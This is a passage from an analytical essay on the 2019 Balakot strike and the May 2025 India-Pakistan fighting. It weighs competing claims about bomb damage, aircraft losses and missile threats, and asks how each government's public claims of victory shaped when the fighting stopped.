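Ruser at first thought it plausible that India had missed on purpose. A bold raid into Pakistan could have satisfied Indian voters without causing the casualties that might have forced Pakistan into a large response. Indian officials could have named such an accurate weapon to show Pakistani commanders that the miss was deliberate.

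In *The Strategist* he instead proposed an error in the target's height. Satellite navigation measures height above a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, while maps usually measure it above mean sea level, and in north-eastern Pakistan the two differ by about 33 metres. A planner who confused them could have aimed each bomb at a point 33 metres above its building. Angles invented for illustration show how this could produce the observed distances. A bomb descending at 45 degrees would pass through that point and, on level ground, land 33 metres beyond the target. But the buildings stood on a ridge, and if the ground beyond them drops 3 metres for every 4 metres of horizontal distance, the bomb gets only 1 metre closer to the slope over those 4 metres and lands 132 metres beyond the target.

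A height error would explain why the bombs missed in nearly the same direction. Their likely paths also point back towards the place where India said it released them. Ruser offers the height error only as a possible explanation. A deliberate offset could look the same, so the images can't show whether the miss was intentional.

### India's reply and the closed madrasa

Indian officials and journalists answered that an intact roof proved little. According to Indian media reports summarised in The Quint, the bombs carried penetrating warheads, which would have left only small holes and killed the occupants without flattening the buildings. Indian Air Force sources told ThePrint that five SPICE 2000s had landed within 2 metres of their aim points. Firstpost reported that Vinayak Bhat, a retired Indian army imagery analyst, saw "four dark spots" on a roof but agreed that the walls and buildings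 were intact.

This reply was somewhat persuasive against the early images. Ruser's picture of 27 February was too coarse to show a one-metre hole, and in the Reuters image such a hole would fill only about one and a half pixels. Ruser conceded on Twitter that India's own pictures might have nine times as much detail as his. He could say only that no structure had been destroyed, but he still expected a bomb of that size to cause considerable structural damage, even with a delayed fuse. Lewis also expected visible damage. In *The Strategist*, Ruser argued that even a version of the bomb with less explosive would have left marks on the buildings that the sharper image would show.

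India's explanations also fit poorly with one another. According to The Wire, officials told the Indian Express that radar images taken on the day of the strike showed roofs missing, and that Pakistan's army replaced them two days later. Missing roofs are inconsistent with the explanation that the bombs made only small holes. DFRLab's picture, taken at 10.24 a.m. on 27 February, about 31 hours after the strike and before the reported repairs, also shows buildings that look undamaged. And if all five bombs hit buildings, something else must have made the craters in the wood. One Indian official said that a SPICE bomb would have buried itself and raised a mound instead, but DFRLab's analyst replied that this would depend on the fuse. The radar images might have settled the argument, but India kept them secret, and the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, said on 2 March that the government would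 publish no evidence.

The bombs therefore very probably missed. Deaths are a little harder to rule out because Pakistan restricted access to the site. According to *India-Pakistan Standoff* (Sevea, 2019), Ghafoor invited ambassadors, UN observers and even Indian civilians or army representatives to visit on the day of the strike, then said the weather did not permit travel. Reporters reached the craters within days, but soldiers kept Reuters out of the madrasa. By 28 February someone had removed a roadside sign that named Masood Azhar, the leader of Jaish-e-Mohammed, as the madrasa's founder.

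Accounts of the casualties conflict, but none cited here supports a toll near 300. Villagers and medical staff told Reuters that nobody had died, and one van driver said the strike had killed some pine trees and a crow. But a Pakistani scholar at Harvard relayed a friend's report of ten ambulances, and an Italian journalist heard from local contacts that 35 people had died. In an audio recording attributed to Jaish-e-Mohammed, a speaker acknowledged that India had targeted the group's centre, though according to Sevea he also said there were no casualties.

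Pakistan had a reason to keep reporters away even if the buildings were undamaged, because it denied that any militant camp existed there. A tour could have disproved India's claim about the bombs but confirmed its claim that Jaish-e-Mohammed ran a camp at the site. Keeping reporters out helped Pakistan maintain its denial, and it also allowed Indian supporters of the strike to continue believing that it had succeeded.

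### The air battle of 27 February

Pakistan scaled back its account of the air battle within hours. In his first tweet about it, reproduced by News 1st (2019), Ghafoor wrote that Pakistan had shot down two Indian aircraft, one falling on each side of the Line of Control. He then said that Pakistan held two pilots, one of them injured. Later that day he told reporters there was "only one", ThePrint reported. The correction did Pakistan little harm, since it had a prisoner and pictures of the wrecked MiG-21. Pakistan still claimed to have shot down a second aircraft, but Williams found no open-source evidence for this.

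India admitted losing the MiG-21 but said that Varthaman had shot down a Pakistani F-16, an American-made fighter considerably newer than his Soviet-designed plane. If that was true, India had at least drawn the air battle. But no photograph, video or satellite image of an F-16 wreck appeared. Williams suggests that Indian villagers who reported a falling F-16 may have seen Varthaman's own jet, which came down just across the Line of Control. A satellite image taken about half an hour after the battle appears to show a faint plume of smoke there.

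On 28 February India showed reporters a fragment of an AIM-120, an American air-to-air missile. The War Zone's *We Cut Through The Conflicting Claims And Misinformation* (2019) explains that F-16s are the only Pakistani aircraft that can carry it, so the fragment showed that F-16s had taken part. It could not confirm India's claim to have destroyed one. Pakistan made the doubtful claim that it had not used F-16s at all. It may have done so because using them against India might have broken the terms on which the United States had sold them.

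In early April American officials told the magazine Foreign Policy that a US count of Pakistan's F-16s had found none missing, according to BloombergQuint's *India Didn't Shoot Down Pakistan's F-16, U.S. Magazine Says*. Ghafoor called on India to admit its real losses, and Udayavani's *Pak military calls for ‘truth’ from India on downing of PAF F-16* (2019) records him still claiming on 5 April that Pakistan had shot down a second Indian aircraft. The Indian Air Force replied on 8 April with two redacted radar images, which Kapoor called "irrefutable evidence", according to The Hindu. The images showed aircraft tracks, one of which was missing from the second image. DFRLab's *IN DEPTH* described the images as unverified and circumstantial. A track can vanish because an aircraft has crashed or dropped behind a hill. The American count isn't conclusive, since it came from unnamed officials,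 but together with the absence of a wreck it makes India's claim unlikely.

India kept the cause of a worse loss quiet for much longer. During the air battle an Indian Mi-17 helicopter crashed at Budgam, near Srinagar, killing six air force personnel on board and a civilian. Rumours of friendly fire circulated by early March, but *The War Zone* could not confirm them, and Williams treated the crash as an accident unrelated to the dogfight. In April the defence analyst Ajai Shukla reported that the air force was under political pressure to delay its inquiry, according to The Wire's *IAF Confirms Budgam Chopper Crash Was Caused by ‘Friendly Fire’*. The inquiry reportedly finished in August, after the election. On 4 October the new air force chief, Rakesh Kumar Singh Bhadauria, admitted that an Indian missile had hit the helicopter. Dawn's *Shooting down our own chopper 'big mistake'* (2019)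 reports that he called this a "big mistake". In *Crash of Air Force Helicopter* (2019), a reply to parliament that November, India's Ministry of Defence still attributed the error to the "war-like situation" that Pakistan had created.

The delay may have affected the stand-down as well as the election. Indians already knew on 27 February that Pakistan had destroyed one of their jets and held its pilot. If they had also known that their own air defences had killed seven people, the government would have found it harder to present the day as anything but a defeat. Pakistan never claimed the helicopter, which made it easier for India to say little about it.

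### How each government showed that it had finished

The official texts were mild for announcements of air strikes. Gokhale, a civilian official rather than a general, announced India's attack as a "non-military preemptive action", chosen partly to avoid civilian casualties. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that "non-military" meant the target was not military. Calling the strike pre-emptive also let India describe it as a response to an expected attack rather than as revenge for Pulwama, which left less need for further punishment.

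But unlike the Indian army in 2016, Gokhale did not say the operation was over. The foreign minister, Sushma Swaraj, came closer the next day in China, when she said India wanted no "further escalation" and had attacked no military installations, according to Arab News' *India says doesn’t want ‘further escalation’ after Pakistan air strikes*.

By then Pakistan had attacked. Its foreign ministry said the strikes had hit a "non-military target", avoiding deaths, to show Pakistan's "right, will and capability for self-defence". ThePrint's *Pakistan says air space violation a warning shot* quotes the ministry as saying, "We have no intention of escalation." The ministry also said the strikes were not a retaliation, and warned India against making attacks on Pakistan a "new normal". According to Crisis Group (2019), Ghafoor said the air force could have hit a major Indian military installation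 but had chosen to strike "in open space".

The Stimson Center notes how similar the two announcements were. Both governments claimed success and stressed that they had chosen targets to avoid civilian deaths. Each could tell its public that it had shown strength and tell the other government that the fighting need not continue.

But neither government accepted the other's description. Pakistan called the strike on Balakot aggression, and India said that Pakistan had aimed at military installations and had missed only because Indian jets intervened. Pakistan attacked even though it had told its public that the Indian raid had failed and killed nobody. The damage at Balakot was only part of its grievance, since India had shown that it could bomb undisputed Pakistani territory. Still, because Pakistan had reported no deaths to avenge, a small reply, such as bombing open ground, may have been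 enough.

### The missile threats

The pilot's capture nearly upset these efforts at restraint. Within hours, videos of him bloodied and blindfolded were circulating in India. That evening Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, called Asim Munir, the head of Pakistan's main intelligence agency, and told him that India was ready to escalate, according to Arab News' *India, Pakistan threatened to unleash missiles at each other*, a Reuters investigation based on five sources. A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat also described an Indian threat to fire at least six missiles. The minister said Pakistan had promised to fire three for every Indian missile. An Indian official told Reuters that India knew of no such threat.

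Later accounts made the night sound even more dangerous. The News International (2024) reports that Bisaria, in his memoirs, put the number of Indian missiles at nine and described Khan trying to telephone Modi at midnight. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, was in Hanoi for a summit with North Korea. According to The Wire, he wrote in 2023 that Swaraj had told him that night that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack and India was preparing its own response. NDTV's *India-Pak Were On Brink Of Nuclear War After Balakot Strike* (2023) reports his claim that American diplomats persuaded each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war, and that no other nation could have done so.

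Memoirs tend to exaggerate their authors' role, and nobody has published evidence of missile preparations. Dalton (2019), in *Signaling and Catalysis in Future Nuclear Crises in South Asia*, traces the story to Pakistani intelligence shared with the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and calls the reporting "incomplete at best". Still, there was probably some sort of threat. Khan told parliament the next day that the danger of a missile attack had been "defused", and Modi lent the story some credence while campaigning.

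Missiles would have taken the crisis well beyond an exchange of air strikes. Analysts in both countries, cited by Dalton, warn against firing them because the targeted country cannot easily tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead. Pakistan had also announced a meeting of its National Command Authority, which controls its nuclear weapons, and Ghafoor said, "I hope you know what the National Command Authority means." The meeting was the first publicly announced one in the body's 19 years to end without a press release.

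### What the pilot's return gave each side

Until it captured Varthaman, Pakistan could claim only that India had failed at Balakot. Indians could dispute who had shot down what, but they could not deny that Pakistan held him, so his capture gave Pakistan a separate measure of success. It was also a visible defeat for Modi, and by the earlier calculation a leader in that position has a stronger reason to attack again.

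Releasing him eased this difficulty without taking away Pakistan's success, because the shoot-down and capture had already happened and Pakistanis had seen the pictures. Khan announced the release on the afternoon of 28 February and called it a gesture of peace, which let him appear both victorious and generous. Pakistan also published a heavily edited video in which Varthaman praised its army. Many Indians believed he had spoken under duress.

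The Indian government could present Varthaman's release differently, which allowed both leaders to take credit for it. In Bisaria's account, as Free Press Journal reports it, India's "coercive diplomacy" had secured his freedom. Varthaman came home to a hero's welcome, and his return removed the most obvious reason for a further Indian strike.

Khan did draw criticism for returning the pilot. In the recording attributed to Jaish-e-Mohammed, the speaker complained that Khan had "turned victory into loss." But militants were only a small part of Khan's audience, and he could point out that Pakistan had shot down the pilot's jet before releasing him.

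Much of this depended on luck. Varthaman ejected safely and survived his capture. If he had died in Pakistani custody, Pakistan would have had no prisoner to return, and Modi would have faced demands for revenge just before an election.

The role of outsiders in the release is less clear. American officials pressed for it and sought an Indian assurance not to fire missiles, according to the Reuters investigation, while the United Arab Emirates spoke to both prime ministers. Pakistan's foreign minister said on 6 March that American "private diplomacy" had worked. Dalton gives outsiders less credit and thinks the fighting stopped mainly because both leaderships were "sufficiently satisfied" with where things stood. The two explanations are compatible, because American officials were urging Khan to do something that already benefited him politically, which probably made him easier to persuade.

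### The lessons each military drew

Ghafoor had said on the day of the air battle that Pakistan did not want to claim victory. But on 9 March the two foreign ministries issued competing accounts. India's ministry said that the Indian strike had "achieved the intended objective" (Embassy of India, Cairo, *Statement by the Spokesperson on India Pakistan Situation*, 2019). Pakistan's spokesman accused India of covering up "its failures and resultant embarrassment" and praised Pakistan's maturity and resolve (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by the Spokesperson, Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Pakistan*, 2019).

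Military leaders drew lessons from these accounts that were hard to reconcile. According to the Stimson Center, Bhadauria told a seminar in 2020 that Balakot had shown that air power could be used below the level of conventional war without losing control of escalation. Many Indians concluded that Pakistan's nuclear threats had been a bluff. Pakistan's air chief said in May 2019 that his force had given a "befitting reply". Khalid Kidwai, a retired Pakistani general, argued that nuclear weapons had deterred India from going beyond "a single unsuccessful airstrike". He described Pakistan's policy as "Quid Pro Quo Plus", meaning that it would respond to a limited attack with more than an equal one.

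Each military thus believed that it could strike and still control what followed. Dalton warned in June 2019 that the rhetoric of the crisis could deepen commitment traps in both countries. Indian leaders had bombed Pakistan proper and told voters that it worked, so a smaller reply to the next massacre would look like retreat. Pakistan had promised to retaliate with more force than it received.

Modi did admit one weakness, in a way that helped him defend a controversial purchase of French Rafale fighters. He said that Pakistan would not have shot Varthaman down if he had been flying one. India also learned from the argument over its missing evidence, and in May 2025 it published video and satellite images on the morning of its strikes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

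### When the evidence came out

Neither government announced a stand-down. The last air attack was on 27 February, and Khan's announcement the next day was the clearest public sign that the fighting was ending, so the dates below run from 28 February. By then attentive readers had grounds to doubt India's account of the strike, and Pakistan had corrected its claim about the pilots, but the public had not seen a sharp image of the roofs. The American count of F-16s and the truth about the helicopter came too late to affect anyone's decision to stop, whether or not one accepts the later argument that falsehoods had prevented a war.

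| Claim | When made | Public evidence against it | Timing from 28 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan: no buildings at the bombed site | 26 February | Photograph of the madrasa's signboard, 26 February | 2 days before |
| Pakistan: two pilots captured | 27 February | Pakistan's own correction, 27 February | 1 day before |
| India: "a very large number" of militants killed | 26 February | Villagers' accounts and DFRLab's satellite comparison, 28 February | Same day |
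| Pakistan: no F-16s used | By early March | Missile fragment shown by India, 28 February | Same day |
| Indian officials: roofs destroyed, then replaced | 2 March | Sharp image of intact roofs on 27 February, analysed in The Strategist on 27 March | 27 days after |
| India: a Pakistani F-16 shot down | 27 February | Reported American count, by 5 April | About 5 weeks after |
| Pakistan: a second Indian aircraft shot down | 27 February | No wreck found, but no decisive disproof | Unsettled |
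| India: no admission that its own missile hit the helicopter | From 27 February | Air force chief's admission, 4 October | 218 days after |

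## India and Pakistan, 7 to 9 May 2025

In May 2025, unlike in 2019, each government had a real success within hours of the first strike. India had hit nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan had shot down Indian fighters. These claims were compatible, so each leader could have claimed victory by his own measure and stopped on the first day, but they fought on until 10 May. The first three days are therefore a fairly good test of whether having a victory to claim is enough to make leaders stand down.

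### The strikes of 7 May

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in a meadow popular with tourists near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Many witnesses said the gunmen had singled out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based armed group Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and later withdrew the claim, according to *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), which draws on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called the attack a false flag operation.

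The political scientist Christopher Clary writes in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) that the debate after Pahalgam was about how and on what scale India would attack, not whether it would. The commitment trap that Dalton warned of in 2019 seems to have worked much as expected.

Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to armed groups. Five were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in the Pakistani province of Punjab. Most were close to the Line of Control or the border, but Muridke and Bahawalpur lay in the heart of Punjab, which India had not attacked so deeply since 1971. Both towns had decades-old links to Lashkar-e-Taiba or Jaish-e-Mohammed. India did not strike Pakistani military targets and called the operation "focused, measured, and non-escalatory".

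Both governments acknowledged the strikes but disagreed about who was killed. Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, including seven women and 15 children. India said they killed more than 100 terrorists, and admitted no civilian deaths. Clary doubts that many militants were at the sites, because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and its authorities had reportedly been emptying likely targets. India's figure is therefore hard to accept. But its claim to have hit the sites did not depend on that figure, because the government had published pictures of the damage.

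### The Indian jets

Pakistan at first claimed to have shot down five Indian aircraft, which the Modern War Institute at West Point lists as three Rafales, a MiG-29 and an Su-30. Pakistan later raised the total to six, five over Indian-administered Kashmir and one over Indian Punjab. The Rafales were the most embarrassing part of the claim for India because it had bought only 36 of these French fighters and Modi had defended the purchase after Balakot.

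The evidence came out much faster than it had in 2019. On 7 May people were sharing photographs of a Rafale's tail fin, an external fuel tank and a French-made missile still attached to its launcher. The Aviationist's *Indian Rafale shot down photos* (2025) reported that some of the pictures supposedly came from a village in Indian Punjab, about 20 kilometres from Bathinda air base. Local officials told Reuters the same day that three aircraft had crashed in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 9 May the Washington Post, after analysing photographs and videos, identified three crash sites in India, two in Kashmir and one in Punjab. It matched wreckage from two of them to a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, an older French fighter, neither of which Pakistan flies.

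Clary adds two reasons to think the wrecks were Indian. Neither air force seems to have sent crewed aircraft into the other's airspace, so a jet that came down in India was probably India's. The Indian government never described any of the crash sites as a Pakistani loss, although it had every reason to if it could. Clary also mentions a video of an alleged fourth site, and concludes there is supporting evidence for up to four Indian losses.

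India neither confirmed nor denied any of this during the fighting. At a briefing on 11 May, the day after the ceasefire, the air force said that losses were part of combat and that all its pilots were home. Clary calls this a "non-denial denial". The government also tried to limit what Indians could read. According to South Asian Voices, an online magazine on the region's security, the news site The Wire became temporarily inaccessible in India after it published a story citing a Pakistani claim about a downed jet.

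India first officially admitted losing jets on 31 May, 24 days after the losses and three weeks after the fighting stopped. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, told Bloomberg TV in Singapore that what mattered was why the jets had gone down. The Star's *India confirms it lost fighter jets in recent Pakistan conflict* (2025) reports that he called Pakistan's claim of six losses "absolutely incorrect" but would not give a number. The Wire's *Three things the CDS interviews in Singapore tell us* adds that he said the losses occurred on the opening night and blamed tactical errors.

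Outside specialists then gave their own counts of India's aircraft losses. RUSI's *Key Questions about the India-Pakistan Aerial Clashes* put them at one Rafale, one MiG-29 and one or two others, probably including an Su-30MKI. The British defence think tank based its count on wreckage with known locations and conversations with officials in several countries. The head of the French air force, General Jérôme Bellanger, told the Associated Press that he had seen evidence of three losses: a Rafale, a Mirage 2000 and a Sukhoi, according to EurAsian Times' *IAF LOST 1 Rafale Aircraft, French Air Force Boss Confirms*.

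| Who | When | Indian aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's military | From 7 May 2025 | Five, including three Rafales; later six |
| Washington Post | 9 May 2025 | Three crash sites, one with a Rafale and one with a Mirage 2000 |
| Clary | 28 May 2025 | Up to four |
| Chauhan | 31 May 2025 | Some, but not six |
| RUSI | About June 2025 | Three or four, including one Rafale |
| Bellanger | Mid-2025 | Evidence of three, including one Rafale |

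The accounts name different aircraft types but may be compatible. If India lost a Rafale, a Mirage 2000, a MiG-29 and an Su-30MKI, the Post, RUSI and Bellanger could all be right, and the total would match Clary's upper figure. This is only one possible way to reconcile the reports, and nobody has published wreckage evidence that would prove all four losses.

The loss of one Indian Rafale is well established by evidence including photographs of its tail and statements by American and French officials. The loss of a second Indian aircraft is nearly as certain, since the Modern War Institute considers at least two losses independently confirmed and American officials also said there were at least two. A third loss is likely and a fourth is possible. Pakistan claims to have shot down six aircraft, including three Rafales, but the evidence it has shown does not support either number.

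How Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft is less clear. Two Indian and three Pakistani officials told Reuters that the Rafale was lost because India misjudged the range of the Chinese-made PL-15 missile (Shah and Patel, 2025, *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear*). According to Dawn's summary, this gave the pilots a "false sense of security". Pakistani officials also credited an electronic attack on Indian communications, but India disputes this. The Indian Air Force denies that PL-15s hit their targets, and TWZ's *Parts of a Pakistani PL 15E air to air missile came down* shows that at least one landed in India fairly intact. A retired Indian general thought ground-based missiles were more likely to be responsible. Clary could not rule out friendly fire, in which case part of Pakistan's apparent success would have been an Indian accident like the one at Budgam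 in 2019.

### India's counterclaims and the counts of 2026

India also claimed to have destroyed Pakistani aircraft. Clary describes its first claims, made around the ceasefire, as plausible but unsupported. Later in 2025, according to Sen's *India Says It Destroyed US, China-Made Jets in Pakistan Conflict* (2025), the head of the Indian Air Force put the total at about a dozen, including five modern fighters and some surveillance planes. The air chief offered no evidence. TWZ reports that Pakistan denied losing any aircraft.

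Some of these losses, if they happened, might have occurred on the ground on 10 May, when India hit several large hangars. Indian social media users soon claimed that one at Bholari had held an Erieye, a Swedish-built radar plane, but the main support for this was an interview with a Pakistani officer who had retired 20 years earlier. No Pakistani loss has public evidence comparable to the pictures of the Rafale's tail.

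By 2026 Indian officials were denying that India had lost any Rafales. In June the air force invited bids for five months of maintenance on all 36 of its Rafales. IANS's *'Disinformation debunked'* (2026) reported that defence officials called this proof that Pakistan had shot none down. The evidence is weak, because a maintenance contract may simply repeat the number of aircraft originally bought. The air force also planned about 2,250 flying hours, but that is 62.5 hours for each of 36 jets or about 64 for each of 35, too small a difference to show whether one is missing. The denial contradicts the photographs, though it doesn't directly contradict Chauhan, who had admitted losing fighters without naming the types.

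The newest count, from November 2026, points the other way but is also weak. The aviation publisher FlightGlobal lists 32 active Indian Rafales in its 2027 directory, down from 35 in the previous edition, according to Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026). Pakistani journalists subtracted 32 from 36, and The Express Tribune's *UK magazine listing points to loss of four Indian Rafales* (2026) treated the difference of four as losses, one more than Pakistan's military claimed. India's defence ministry rejected the figure, according to Madhyamam's *FlightGlobal says active IAF Rafale jets down to 32* (2026).

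FlightGlobal gives no reason for the drop. According to 观察者网's *印度不肯公布战损，英国报告：印军“阵风”又少3架* (2026), a Chinese news report, the underlying database relies on sightings, flight tracking and published defence information, and India objected that its air force had not supplied the numbers. A jet that was under repair or had not been photographed lately might drop off such a list. The earlier figure of 35 fits the loss of one Rafale in May 2025, but it is hard to see why three more combat losses would take another year to appear.

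The same directory also lists seven Pakistani Erieyes, down from nine. Its figures are better read as inconclusive about both countries' claims, because anyone who takes the Rafale figure as proof of Pakistan's claims should also take the Erieye figure as support for India's.

None of these later counts could have influenced the decisions of May 2025. By the evening of 7 May, Pakistanis had photographs to support a claim of victory, while Indians had seen pictures of wrecked buildings in Bahawalpur and Muridke. The Indian government would not discuss whether it had lost any jets.

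### The chance to stop on the first day

Clary argues that the conflict could have ended on 7 May. India would have shown that it could hit armed groups anywhere in Pakistan, and Pakistan would have shown that India suffered heavy losses when it tried. Each government could then have stopped with a success to show its public.

According to McClafferty, Indian interviewees and analysts maintain that India offered Pakistan this way out on 7 May, using the military hotline to say that it had hit only terrorist sites and would stop if Pakistan did not escalate. India benefits from having looked restrained, but the account fits its public statement that morning and its choice of targets. India had also just lost several jets, which gave it a reason to stop fighting that day, before anyone could confirm the losses.

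Pakistan's leaders apparently judged that shooting down the jets was not enough to restore deterrence. Clary infers this from what Pakistan did next, since nobody has published a record of their discussions. Pakistan's military spokesman gave the inference some support on 9 May, when he said that India "should take a hit" for the damage it had done and that "so far, we have been protecting ourselves". On this view, the air battle was self-defence and Pakistan had not yet retaliated.

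The distinction makes some sense. The jets came down in India, but only after the missiles had struck Pakistan. If Pakistan had done nothing more, Indian planners could have concluded that they could bomb Punjab again and needed only better air tactics. Pakistan had also called the strikes an act of war and promised to retaliate, and Kidwai, a retired Pakistani general, had described the country's policy after 2019 as giving more than an equal reply. A spokesman could perhaps have presented the six downed jets as the promised retaliation, but Pakistan's leaders seem not to have tried this.

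The earlier calculation about when leaders stop leaves out this motive because it counts only the support a leader loses at home. Let D be the harm a leader expects in future crises if the rival learns that it can attack cheaply. If another round would prevent that harm, the leader stops only when

L(1 − p) + D < C.

L, the support lost in a visible defeat, is again 10, and C, the loss from another round, is again 4. If the public almost certainly believes the victory claim, so that p is 0.9, the leader loses only 1 at home by stopping, but any D above 3 is still enough to keep the fighting going. Once D is larger than C, the leader fights on even if every citizen believes the claim.

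These numbers are invented, but they show why a victory on 7 May could satisfy Pakistan's public without satisfying its generals. The victory claims after Zhenbao had fallen short for much the same reason.

Outside pressure was also weak. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called both governments on 8 May to urge restraint, but Vice President JD Vance said the same day that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". In Kashmir, a ceasefire that had held along the Line of Control since 2021 collapsed after the first strikes, and the armies never paused. Shelling there killed more than 50 people before the conflict ended, and Clary thinks these may have been most of the conflict's deaths. Even if the two air forces had stopped on 7 May, the fighting would have continued until commanders on the Line of Control stopped too.

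### The drone attacks that Pakistan denied

After a fairly quiet day, Indian air defences began firing on the night of 7 May. India said that Pakistan had sent drones and missiles against 15 places in northern and western India. The attacks seem to have continued the following night, and by 9 May India put their number at several hundred. Pakistan's military spokesmen denied all of them until the last night of the conflict. Pakistani writers whom McClafferty cites still present 8 May as a day of deliberate restraint.

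Clary concludes that Pakistan probably did launch the drones. Videos, eyewitness accounts and debris leave no doubt that India fired guns and missiles on both nights. Their targets are harder to establish, since he found no pictures of drone wreckage in India from the mornings of 8 or 9 May. Indian newspapers later reported that most of the drones were cheap and basic, perhaps meant to clutter radar screens and reveal where the air defences were. That would explain the lack of damage, which satellite images support. It might also explain the denial, because an attack meant to gather information gives a government little to boast about, though no Pakistani official has said so.

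On the morning of 8 May, India sent its own drones against Pakistani air defences. It described this as a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity", and said it had knocked out a radar at Lahore. Pakistan reported drones over 11 sites, one civilian death, four wounded soldiers and some damaged equipment.

Indians who trusted their government saw a Pakistani attack and a proportionate Indian reply. The Pakistani public had heard only denials of the Pakistani attack, so the Indian drones looked like a second unprovoked assault in two days. Pakistan's military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Some members of Pakistan's elite complained privately that the government had invited more aggression by not hitting back the previous night. If Clary is right about the drones, Pakistan had attacked that night, but its government could not say so without withdrawing its denial.

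Pakistan's denial of the Indian raids in 2016 had helped to calm its public. Denying its own attack in May 2025 had the opposite effect, because a government that conceals an attack gets no credit for it at home, and the enemy's reply looks unprovoked. The denial probably lowered p in the calculation for Pakistan's leaders. On 7 May they could point to the jets, but a day later many Pakistanis believed that India had struck twice and that their own side had only defended itself.

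There was also no tacit collusion of the kind Carson found in Korea, because India did not help keep the drone attacks secret. It announced them, listed the places targeted and responded openly.

Even Pakistanis who believed India's account might have thought its response excessive. Pakistan's drones had reportedly gone to comparatively small cities, while India's reached Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest. The Indian Air Force also had its own reasons to attack radars, whatever message the government meant to send. Each radar it destroyed left Pakistan less able to stop a larger air attack later. On 7 May India had left air defences alone to look restrained, which may have contributed to the loss of its jets.

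The second night followed the same sequence. India reported sending armed drones against four air defence sites and destroying another radar, while Pakistan said it had shot down 48 Indian drones between the evening of 8 May and midday on 9 May. By then Pakistan's spokesman was promising to respond at a time of Pakistan's choosing. India attacked Pakistani air bases that night, and Pakistan launched an operation, which this time it acknowledged.

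### False reports and the pressure to continue

Both publics also heard about battles that had not taken place. South Asian Voices describes a student in New Delhi who panicked on 7 May when television channels falsely reported a Pakistani strike on her home town of Sopore. In Karachi and Peshawar, a video falsely presented as an Indian naval attack on Karachi's port frightened residents. Indian channels, including national broadcasters, reported that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear base and damaged the port, and illustrated such stories with footage from Gaza and other conflicts. India's navy later said that it had prepared to strike Karachi but never did. Leading Pakistani channels and journalists spread unverified claims of military victories.

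Deepfakes, realistic videos or recordings made with AI, showed Modi and Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, conceding defeat. People who asked the chatbot Grok to check such material sometimes got wrong answers.

Government restrictions made claims harder to check. India blocked thousands of accounts on X, and Pakistan banned Indian YouTube channels. Fact-checkers at Alt News and elsewhere exposed many of the fakes, but Alt News faced harassment and defamation suits. India's home ministry did warn broadcasters against dramatising the conflict, saying that viewers would grow numb to real alarms, which could hamper the emergency services.

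South Asian Voices argues that false reports make de-escalation harder because they inflame the public and push leaders into uncompromising positions. This is plausible, but the magazine doesn't measure the effect. McClafferty's interviewees in both countries said there were so many contradictory reports that it was hard to tell which sources to trust, and McClafferty calls false information a "potential" accelerant of escalation. Neither source identifies a decision that a false report changed or includes polling from the four days of fighting.

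False reports could also have either reduced or increased public pressure to keep fighting. A viewer in Delhi who believed that Karachi's port was burning might have felt that India had done enough, or might have expected the navy to keep attacking and felt cheated by a ceasefire. A false report of a strike on Sopore gives people a reason to demand revenge, while a fake video of the enemy's leader conceding defeat suggests that the war is won.

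The evidence that public beliefs raised the pressure to continue is therefore stronger for Pakistan's denial of the drone attacks than for the television stories. For the denial, Clary can at least cite complaints in Pakistan on the same day, which officials could not answer in the obvious way without contradicting their own position. Many of the false reports were still circulating on 10 May, but any pressure they created did not prevent a ceasefire that day.

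## The air base strikes and ceasefire of 10 May 2025

By midnight on 9 May both governments had successes to show their publics, but they were still fighting. The conflict peaked and ended within the next 17 hours. India struck at least eleven Pakistani military sites, Pakistan fired ballistic missiles and drones at Indian bases, and the two armies agreed by telephone to cease fire at 5 p.m. Indian time on 10 May. Satellite images soon showed wrecked hangars and cratered runways in Pakistan and almost nothing comparable in India, but people in both countries celebrated a victory.

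### The night of 9–10 May

It is still unclear who fired first that night. According to Clary's Stimson Center study, Indian air defences intercepted something near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres from the border, shortly after midnight Indian time. Indian press reports identified it as a Fatah-II, a Pakistani short-range ballistic missile. Indian officials said that high-speed missile attacks on air bases in Indian Punjab began after 1.40 a.m. About half an hour later, Pakistan's military spokesman said India had fired six missiles that all landed in India, five of them on the city of Amritsar. Clary found no evidence for this. He suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for using ballistic missiles, or may have misread signs of an Indian attack that was in fact coming.

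Other chronologies give a different order. McClafferty puts the start of India's strikes at 1.40, the time Indian officials gave for the start of Pakistan's missile attacks. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) reports that each government accused the other of escalating. India said it was answering drones and missiles, and Pakistan said it was answering strikes on three of its air bases. As long as the order was unsettled, people in both countries could believe that their own side had only retaliated.

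The Indian air force listed eleven targets. It hit the air bases at Nur Khan, Rafiqui, Rahim Yar Khan and Sukkur first, then those at Sargodha, Bholari and Jacobabad. It also attacked a drone command site at Murid and radars at Chunian, Arifwala and Pasrur. Air Marshal Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said the leadership had decided to "strike where it would hurt". India used decoy drones, drones that home in on radar signals, and cruise missiles, including the BrahMos, which it developed with Russia.

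Pakistan named its attack Operation Bunyanum Marsoos, a Quranic phrase for a firm, united structure. It fired Fatah missiles and sent larger drones than on the previous nights. According to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan Army announces conclusion of Operation Bunyanum Marsoos* (2025), the military said it had engaged 26 targets and caused "major damages" at 15 air and aviation bases. It also claimed to have destroyed two BrahMos storage sites and neutralised two batteries of the S-400, India's Russian-made air defence system.

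### What the images showed

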